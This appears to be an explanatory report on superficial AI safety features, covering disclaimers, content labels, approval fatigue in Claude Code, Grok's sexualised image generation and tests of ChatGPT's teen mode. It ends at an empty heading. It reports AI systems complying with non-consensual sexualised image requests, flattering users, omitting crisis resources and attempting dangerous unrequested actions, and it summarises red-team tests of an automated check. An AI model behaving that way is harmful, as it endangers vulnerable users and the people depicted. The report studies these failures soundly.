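# Superficial safety features in AI products and the role of organisational priorities

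## What is a superficial safety feature?

A safety feature of an AI product, such as a chatbot, image generator or companion app, is any part of the product or the procedures around it that the company presents as reducing harm. The harm may be to the user, as when a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves, or to other people, as when it helps someone write malicious software. A safety feature is superficial when it exists or is advertised but makes little difference to that harm. The term describes only the feature's effect, so an engineer may have built a superficial feature in earnest, and it may even be the best that anyone knew how to build.

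Most products combine several kinds of measure:

- Developers train the model itself to refuse, by showing it examples of dangerous requests with suitable answers or by rewarding it for declining.
- Around the model they place standing instructions, which it receives before every conversation, and classifiers, which are separate programs that sort messages or users into categories such as "possible self-harm" or "probably under 18" and can trigger a block or an alert.
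- Account settings change what a particular user can do. A parent might link an account to a teenager's and switch off certain features at night.
- Warnings and labels give the user information, for instance that an answer may be wrong or that a program made an image.
- Human reviewers read conversations that a classifier has flagged and decide whether to act.
- Company policies commit staff to certain steps, such as testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release.

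These measures depend on one another. For example, a classifier that flags a message protects people only if another part of the system blocks the message or a person reads it.

### Superficial and imperfect

Every safety feature sometimes fails, so failure alone doesn't make one superficial. Suppose a filter blocks seven in ten requests for malicious software, however people word them, and the company publishes that figure. Customers can then plan for the requests it misses. Suppose a second filter blocks every direct request but allows the same request once the user rephrases it. Anyone who seriously wants the software will rephrase, so the second filter does little to prevent harm, even though it would look excellent in a demonstration.

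Whether a safety feature is superficial depends on what the company said it would do and what it led users to expect. Users' expectations matter because people change their behaviour when they feel protected. A parent who trusts an alert to arrive may watch less closely, so a feature that rarely works could leave a family worse off than no feature at all. No agreed number separates "little" effect from "some", and the judgement depends heavily on the claim.

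An invented example makes the point with arithmetic. A chatbot company announces that it will alert parents when a teenager is in crisis. The system recognises 80% of teenage users as teenagers. Of those it recognises, 30% have a parent who has linked an account. The classifier detects 50% of crises among the teenagers with linked parents. The share of crises that produce an alert is therefore

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%.

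In an example with invented figures, a system recognises 800 out of 1,000 teenagers in crisis as teenagers. Of those, 240 have a linked parent, and 120 of those parents get an alert. Every part of the feature is real, but it alerts a parent in only 12% of cases. A perfect classifier would raise that to 24%, and adding perfect age recognition would raise it to 30%, because the other 70% of teenagers have no linked parent. ChatGPT's protections for teenagers also depend on a chain of steps.

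Whether this alert is superficial depends on what the company promises. "Parents who link their accounts may receive an alert" is a fair description of an imperfect feature, since those parents hear about half of the crises. The alert would be superficial if the company said "We alert parents when a teenager is in crisis", because parents receive no alert in 880 of 1,000 crises, though the other 120 alerts still matter to the families who get them.

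Machine-learning researchers also use "superficial" in a narrower sense, to describe how safety training changes a model internally. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) describes safety training as changing mostly the first few pieces, while later ones stay close to what the untrained model would have written. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2026) treats safety training as teaching a model to choose between a safe and an unsafe direction. In a release from NC State (2026), their university, Li called for methods that would let a model reconsider that choice throughout its answer. Shallow training can make a product's refusals easy to get around, so it is one possible cause of a superficial safety feature. It is unrelated to the main weakness of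 the alert above, which is that most parents never signed up.

### Two gaps between form and substance

Sociologists have long studied organisations whose official procedures have little to do with their results. The classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They separated an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) from its day-to-day work, and argued that the structure can grow without steering the work because it brings legitimacy. Law, public opinion and the professions define what a responsible organisation looks like, and an organisation that fits the definition wins support and resources whether or not the required procedures are efficient. One of their examples was safety, which led organisations to take on safety programmes and safety professionals once it became a public issue.

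When official procedures fit the work badly, close inspection would only record the misfit, so organisations loosen the connection between the procedures and the work. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect their work closely. Goals shift from results to activities, so that hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and performance data become scarce. Boards, accreditors and government agencies go along with this because they also find it easier to accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith that hold such an organisation together are "in no way fraudulent", and they took no position on whether society is worse off for it.

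Later work distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that researchers had concentrated on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. A policy-practice gap exists when nobody carries out a rule or promise, and a means-ends gap exists when people carry it out faithfully but it doesn't produce the intended result. Suppose a company promises human review of every conversation flagged for self-harm. If nobody staffs the review queue, there is a policy-practice gap. If reviewers read every conversation within the hour but have no way to reach the user, there is a means-ends gap, because the company keeps its promise without making the user safer.

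The two gaps also have different remedies. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) traces the policy-practice gap to a lack of will or capacity, and a determined management can in principle supply either. This gap can also open slowly through what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to breaking a rule because nothing has gone wrong yet. More effort at the same task does not close a means-ends gap. According to Bromley and Powell, organisations with this gap tend instead to develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their core goals.

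Both gaps occur in AI. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics and concluded that many companies had published principles but relatively few had made lasting changes to match. *False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, gives a technical example of the means-ends gap. They studied probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity to spot harmful requests, and found in controlled experiments that the probes had learned surface patterns in the wording rather than harmfulness itself. A company could run such a detector on every message, exactly as its policy required, and still miss harmful requests that were worded differently.

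Means-ends gaps are common where results are hard to see. Wijen (2014) developed this argument in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* using voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for responsibly caught fish. Shoppers cannot observe how the products were made, and studies disagree on whether the labels help. Wijen also argued that designers who want to stop firms from adopting a standard in name only write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives. Uniform rules suit varied circumstances badly, so better compliance can widen the gap between means and ends. His argument is theoretical, but it seems to apply to chatbots too. For example, a rule that a crisis-line number must appear whenever a user types the word "suicide" is simple to check, but it does nothing for a user in despair who never types the word.

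An ineffective safety feature does not reveal a company's intent, because dishonesty and disorganisation can produce the same feature. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some of the gaps were intentional, while others emerged from local decisions that nobody coordinated.

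### Safety work and the safety of work

A distinction from research on workplace accidents helps to explain why ineffective measures survive. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) define safety work as the activities an organisation carries out mainly to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and training sessions. The safety of work is the outcome that people do not get hurt. Safety work may contribute to that outcome, but Rae and Provan argue that it is primarily a performance. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, organisations rely instead on evidence that safety work took place.

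Provan and Rae (2020) described how safety work is supposed to prevent injuries in a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* A safety induction, for example, should change what a worker knows, which should change how the worker acts, which should prevent an injury, but any of these steps can fail. They gave three reasons why organisations do safety work anyway: to demonstrate safety to outsiders such as inspectors, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks.

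Rae and Provan do not conclude that organisations should abandon safety work, because an organisation that did none could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not stay in business. They also accept that some safety work prevents injuries, but doubt that anyone can reliably say which. AI companies are in a similar position, because people can see a published test report or a new parental control as soon as it appears, but cannot see a crisis that did not happen.

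### From greenwashing to safetywashing

"Safetywashing" means presenting a product, a company or a piece of research as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. It overlaps only partly with superficial safety features, because a company can oversell a feature that works reasonably well or ship a useless one without promoting it.

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", in *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, although a commenter remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the land and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected similar behaviour in the AI industry as safety attracted more money and attention. He pointed to a start-up that planned to train models to operate other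 software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

Scholl conceded that greenwashing often does some real good, a point that later users of the word tend to omit. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up surely care. The analogy with AI also has a weakness, because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but experts disagree about what makes an AI system safe. Critics can therefore easily apply the label to any approach they reject.

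In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the term measurable by asking whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score a model's safety, measure anything different from general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, and put them on a common scale in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then computed PC₁, the set of weights that captures the largest share of the differences between models. Model i's capabilities score is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, and this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 100% means identical order and −100% means reversed order.

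| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
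| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

On every benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top four benchmarks behave like further tests of capability. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model and report the rise as progress on safety. The bottom rows show the opposite danger, with more capable models more inclined to flatter. The choice of formula can also matter. Ren and colleagues scored calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in two common ways on the same exam questions. One measure correlated with plain accuracy at 20.1% and the other at 95.5%.

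If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, even if the benchmark correlates highly with capability. A high correlation does undermine a developer's claim to have done something for safety beyond making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues point out that a benchmark is not necessarily good just because its correlation is low. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures for current ones may differ.

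By 2026 the term "safety washing" had moved further from its original meaning. *Safety Washing*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that year, applies it to the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current tests, which can happen without anyone misleading anyone. The paper sorts the problem into five mechanisms and offers auditors a scoring scheme, the Safety Washing Index. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) contains a related rule that a safety claim should match the level at which its evidence was gathered. A high refusal rate in a laboratory test supports a claim about the model, but a claim that parents will hear about a crisis needs evidence from the product in use, including how many parents have linked an account.

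## How can a safety feature be present in a product and do little?

A safety feature prevents harm only if several steps work. A user has to notice a warning, a label on an AI-made video has to stay with the file until someone watches it, and a person who approves an action has to look at what the action does. Researchers, journalists and one AI company have measured how often these steps fail in products for general and professional use.

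### Warnings that disappear

A medical disclaimer tells the user that a chatbot is not a doctor and that its answer cannot replace a doctor's advice. To find out how often chatbots give one, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they put each question three times to models from OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), xAI (Grok) and DeepSeek. They counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional, and excluded the common advice to see a doctor.

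| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, and others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

A trend that starts from a single model is weak evidence, but comparisons within one company also show a decline. Google's disclaimer rate fell from 57.2% to 2.1% between one Flash model and the next. Disclaimers were also uneven across topics from the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers on medication safety, where a mistake can poison someone.

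Sharma and colleagues also showed the models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the disclaimer rate for these images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave a disclaimer for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type. Weighting the four 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%, so the fall was probably smaller than reported.

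Developers do not publish their internal rules for disclaimers, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell which design changes caused the decline. They tested the models through the developer interface, so they would have missed any fixed notice that a consumer app displays beside the chat. On images, the more accurate models gave fewer warnings (a correlation of −0.64), and a developer might argue that better answers need fewer of them. Sharma and colleagues reply that even an accurate model is no substitute for professional advice, and that a fluent answer without a warning encourages users to trust it too much.

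If a company says that its chatbot warns users about medical answers, a missing disclaimer is a policy-practice gap. Restoring the disclaimer would close that gap but could leave a means-ends gap, because people easily skip a sentence that comes with every answer. Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers but did not measure whether anyone reads them. They recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting the disclaimer seems more promising than simply including one every time, because a warning that two particular drugs may interact contains information about that answer, and not just a reminder that the product is a chatbot. To know that either kind of disclaimer works, a company would have to test whether people who see it are more likely to check the answer or call a doctor.

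### Labels that do not reach the viewer

Technology companies have promised to tell people when an image or video comes from AI. Their main method is Content Credentials, a standard that six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began to develop in 2021. The program that generates a video attaches a record to the file stating which software made it, and a social media platform can read the record and show a label. Viewers see the label only if the program attaches the record and the platform reads it and displays the label where people look.

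For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file carried the record, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube showed users any notice, which was in a description they had to click to open and did not mention AI.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform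 that had not improved.

The two gaps can occur together. OpenAI kept its promise to attach the record to Sora videos, but the record could not help viewers once a platform had removed it, which is a means-ends gap. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use the standard to label AI video, so the missing label was a policy-practice gap on their part. Meta's and Pinterest's promises covered only images, so the Post's video test was not evidence that they had broken them, though Indicator's tests also included images.

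A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that the standard was one part of the company's strategy and that adoption would take time. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the October findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. The improvement by March gives that reply some support. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, also noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models in the March results, so labelling can work when both the AI developer and the platform implement it. At the time, Meta did not appear to be attaching Content Credentials to files from its meta.ai site, although it sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard.

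When a label is missing, a viewer could in principle ask the generator's maker whether its system made the file. In August 2026 Indicator looked for public tools for checking this at 13 companies and found none at seven of them, even though new laws appeared to require one. Only one of the other six companies' tools recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

The Post cites research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara, who found that labelling content as AI-generated was effective at informing people that it was fake. But someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that attaches no record, and a viewer who expects labels may then mistake the unlabelled fake for a real recording. A working system would need regular outside tests and the participation of every large generator and platform. It would also have to avoid suggesting that unlabelled material is genuine.

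### Approval that becomes a habit

Many AI products rely on a person to approve what the system is about to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Some commands can delete files or send private data elsewhere, so for a long time the tool asked by default before running them. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

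A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them. To test attention directly, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers who did coding work in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

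Anthropic tested the same commands against an automated check that it planned to offer in place of manual approval. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed only six that testers had refused. The testers and the check both allowed the remaining 110.

Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have paid less attention than an owner would. But low stakes do not easily explain why they got worse during a session, because the stakes did not change. Evidence from real use points in the same direction but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the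 automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Claude Code's manual approval feature displayed approval requests as promised and people answered them, but dangerous commands usually still went through. More requests would have made this worse, because people refused less often as the number of requests grew.

Anthropic responded by switching the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The automated check now blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, and the tool returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The check also makes mistakes, and an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted during real work at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action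 as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

That advice helps only if the review differs from the one that failed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human oversight becomes nominal when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge a system. They would automate low-risk actions, show people the evidence when they confirm medium-risk ones, and send high-risk actions through an independent check. For high-stakes decisions, they would also have reviewers write down their reasons in their own words. They do not test whether these steps help. Anthropic's experiment suggests a way to find out. Any company that relies on human approval could plant harmless test requests and publish the share its reviewers catch.

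### Restrictions that leave another way in

In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted the image tools of its chatbot Grok in several steps. People can use Grok by tagging its public account in a post on the social network X, through a tab inside X, or through a separate app and website. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI introduced a button on 23 and 24 December 2025 that let users edit images on X, including other people's. Users soon asked Grok to undress the people in photographs. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.

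The first restriction was a paywall, with Grok announcing on 9 January that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images (Fortune, 2026). Subscribers could still make the images, although in theory the authorities could identify them more easily because they have a credit card on file. The separate Grok app continued to generate images without a subscription, RNZ (2026) reported the next day.

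On 14 January X announced a broader restriction. According to DW, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Gizmodo noted that the rules still differed depending on whether a user tagged the account or opened the Grok tab.

These steps coincided with a large drop in public images of people in minimal clothing. The Canadian commissioner's report cites the nonprofit AI Forensics, which found such people in more than half of the Grok images it sampled at the end of December, but in close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested what Grok would still do on request. They submitted fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates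 sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images at the earlier rate, but that in mid-January the chatbot complied with 45 of the reporters' 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was especially vulnerable. Late in January it complied with 29 of 43 requests, and Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to the product or chance. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

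The restrictions probably reduced the public harm, but most private requests still succeeded. Some of the earlier material remained online. In June 2026, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

When Reuters sent xAI detailed questions, the company replied several times with "Legacy Media Lies". X and xAI gave the Canadian commissioner a fuller answer, saying that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate and that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round the safeguards. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, after Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, X said it had promptly tightened its protections and that they are designed to refuse requests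 for explicit images of minors or real people.

The Reuters test suggests that the safeguards could fail even without determined evasion. The reporters disguised nothing and often told Grok outright that the person had not consented. But they did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts, so X's narrower claim about explicit images could still be true.

The paywall limited access to xAI's image tool on X, but it did not stop subscribers from making abusive images. To work, the same restriction would have to apply wherever people can use the tool, and the company would have to measure abuse in all of those places. At the time of the Canadian investigation, xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to count harmful images from the separate app and website. In June 2026 the Office acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of safeguards,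 but found that they had not shown these to be effective. According to the Office's news release, the companies have since agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that the safeguards work.

### Training that changes only typical answers

A model can also behave well in the situations its developers prepared it for but less well in others. If the examples in its safety training resemble one another, the model may learn what they have in common but little about the underlying harm. Two related problems are the shallow safety training that Bach and colleagues describe and the reliance on wording that Wang and colleagues found in detectors.

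Drawing on research into such failures, Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a model that follows its rules under one set of conditions may not do so with different tools, incentives or monitoring. A model that looks safe when testers grade single replies can still fail over a long conversation, as risk builds up. Their paper synthesises other people's work and does not estimate how often this happens in products on sale.

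Shallow training produces a means-ends gap that a company can easily miss. The company trains the model as planned and the model passes the safety tests, but if the tests resemble the training examples, passing is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations. Developers can partly guard against this by testing on cases they have never seen. Anthropic did so for the automated check in Claude Code, which is a separate program from the model that writes the code. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, first gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the check against them. Apollo then tried a second set that it had withheld. Of the attacks in that set, the strengthened check caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.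 Anthropic interprets the result on the unseen attacks as a sign that the improvement was general, but cautions that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

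## Do the teen protections in ChatGPT and other chatbots work when tested?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of the ordinary ChatGPT app for users aged 13 to 17. The mode consists of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections", including new study tools and more alerts for parents. Users enter the mode if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's age prediction, which estimates age from how someone uses an account, suggests that they are under 18. Parents can link their account to their teenager's to set time limits and receive alerts about dangers such as possible self-harm. Fortune (2026) reports that both must agree to the link, but OpenAI wants the mode to be safe without it.

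The main outside test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The organisation, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, spent five weeks testing ChatGPT on teen accounts before OpenAI announced the new mode, and repeated the tests afterwards. ChatGPT reliably refused sexual roleplay, but parental alerts, age prediction and several other protections often did not work as a parent would expect. OpenAI disputes some of these findings, and its objection to the test of parental alerts is serious.

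### How the test worked

The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026 and the second from 25 August to 28 September. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round. In the first round they used paid accounts, some registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent, others registered to a 17-year-old with no parent linked. In the second they added free accounts and other ages. They kept the default settings unless they were testing a particular control.

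The mental-health part used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource. Testers counted an answer as providing one if it named a crisis hotline, referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional, or pointed to a general medical resource. They also recorded whether ChatGPT encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult, and a panel of clinicians separately scored the quality of the answers.

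The psychiatrists chose the 201 prompts beforehand, so nobody could decide after reading an answer whether help had been necessary. But the two rounds ran one after the other, so a change to the underlying model between July and September could look like an effect of the teen mode. Common Sense Media also did not calculate inter-rater agreement, which measures how often different reviewers give the same answer the same score. The omission matters more for judging quality than for checking whether an answer contains a hotline.

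ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. OpenAI's funding would be a reason to judge ChatGPT leniently, so it does not readily explain such critical results, though funding from OpenAI's competitors might be a reason to judge it harshly.

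Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". Under the organisation's rules, set out in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a severe harm that occurs often enough determines the overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere, so the individual results are more informative than the rating.

### Answers to teenagers in crisis

The table shows how ChatGPT answered the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent.

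| What the answer contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and may be chance, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. More importantly, ChatGPT offered no crisis resource for about a quarter of these prompts in each round. Common Sense Media requires products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and ChatGPT missed that threshold for suicide and self-harm, for eating disorders, and for psychosis and mania.

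Hotline mentions fell more, and the change varied widely by topic. The share of answers with a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of answers offered some kind of crisis resource in both rounds. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts judged that none of them needed one. A teenager who sees many unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

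*ChatGPT poses "unacceptable risk" to teens, third-party testing shows* (Fried, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply that its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both findings could be true, because ChatGPT might display more hotlines overall but fewer in the conversations where psychiatrists consider them necessary. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared.

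The clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. In a series of prompts about an eating disorder, for example, ChatGPT refused to set a minimum calorie intake, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the user to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. Answers were about half as long as before, which helps someone in distress, but they used harder words. On matched prompts, the reading level rose from about eighth grade to about tenth grade in the American system.

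Before the launch, virtually all of ChatGPT's answers to the crisis prompts also contained at least one question, usually a check on whether the user was in immediate danger. After the launch, only 13% contained any question. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had criticised ChatGPT for often ending its answers with questions that kept the conversation going. If OpenAI responded by cutting questions in general, it may have removed useful safety checks too. ChatGPT still ended crisis answers with offers to keep talking.

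### Alerts to parents

Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no earlier conversations and linked each to a parent's account to find out what triggers an alert. They posed as four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from a few minutes to 45 minutes, or up to an hour for two of the characters. Testers described the crisis explicitly within the first few exchanges of every conversation, but none of the conversations triggered an alert.

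Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts, including repeats, from the first account, and 541 of them called for a crisis resource. The parent's account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from the second account, and 251 of them called for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither gave the time of the conversation, and no more arrived when the testers continued to discuss the same dangers. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a single conversation is.

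OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that several accounts linked for longer than the activation period still sent no alerts.

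OpenAI's objection weakens the test considerably. If the tester finished within three hours of linking the accounts, no alert could have arrived, however well the classifier worked. The accounts that did produce alerts had long histories of sensitive conversations, but they had also been linked for a long time, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains the alerts. Common Sense Media's conclusion about history depends on the accounts that had been linked for more than three hours, and it does not say how many there were. If Siegel is right about those accounts, an explicit first disclosure can go unreported even when the link is active, but the test does not show how often that happens.

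The waiting time is also a weakness of the product, because a parent who links the accounts when worried one evening will receive no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI updated its help page to mention the waiting time only after reviewing the test.

Alerts appear to have become faster. In October 2025 Common Sense Media found that they frequently took more than 24 hours, while the two that arrived after the launch took under an hour. OpenAI has also added alerts about eating disorders, which started on 10 September, and *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) describes a new notice for parents whose children break ChatGPT's rules on violence. OpenAI may have chosen not to send alerts for some disclosures, since a system sensitive enough to catch every first disclosure would probably also send more false alarms.

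All of this applies only to families who have linked their accounts, and a teenager can undo the link at any time. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, a post written before the tests, Torney and Radesky asked OpenAI how many families had linked accounts. They noted that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Without that figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many alerts never arrive because no parent is linked.

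### Recognising that a user is under 18

A teenager who claims to be an adult at sign-up gets the teen mode only if age prediction identifies them as a minor. Testers registered several accounts to a 19-year-old and behaved like much younger users. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours, about topics such as puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. They eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT repeated this age correctly in its answers, but none of the accounts switched to the teen mode.

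OpenAI told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks, and that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting the age a user states. While it assesses an account, the user gets some extra protections, though weaker ones than in the teen mode. The test ended after a week, so the accounts might have switched to the teen mode later. OpenAI also considers how long an account has existed, and new test accounts may be harder to classify than one a child has used for months.

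Even so, two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use the adult version, particularly since parental alerts depend on a linked teen account. OpenAI has a reason to be cautious, because an adult mistaken for a child has to verify their age through an outside company to leave the teen mode. But it could switch on the full teen settings as soon as a user says they are 13, and then take two weeks to decide whether to keep them. This would leave far fewer children unprotected, though some adults would lose features for a few days.

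### Controls that parents can set

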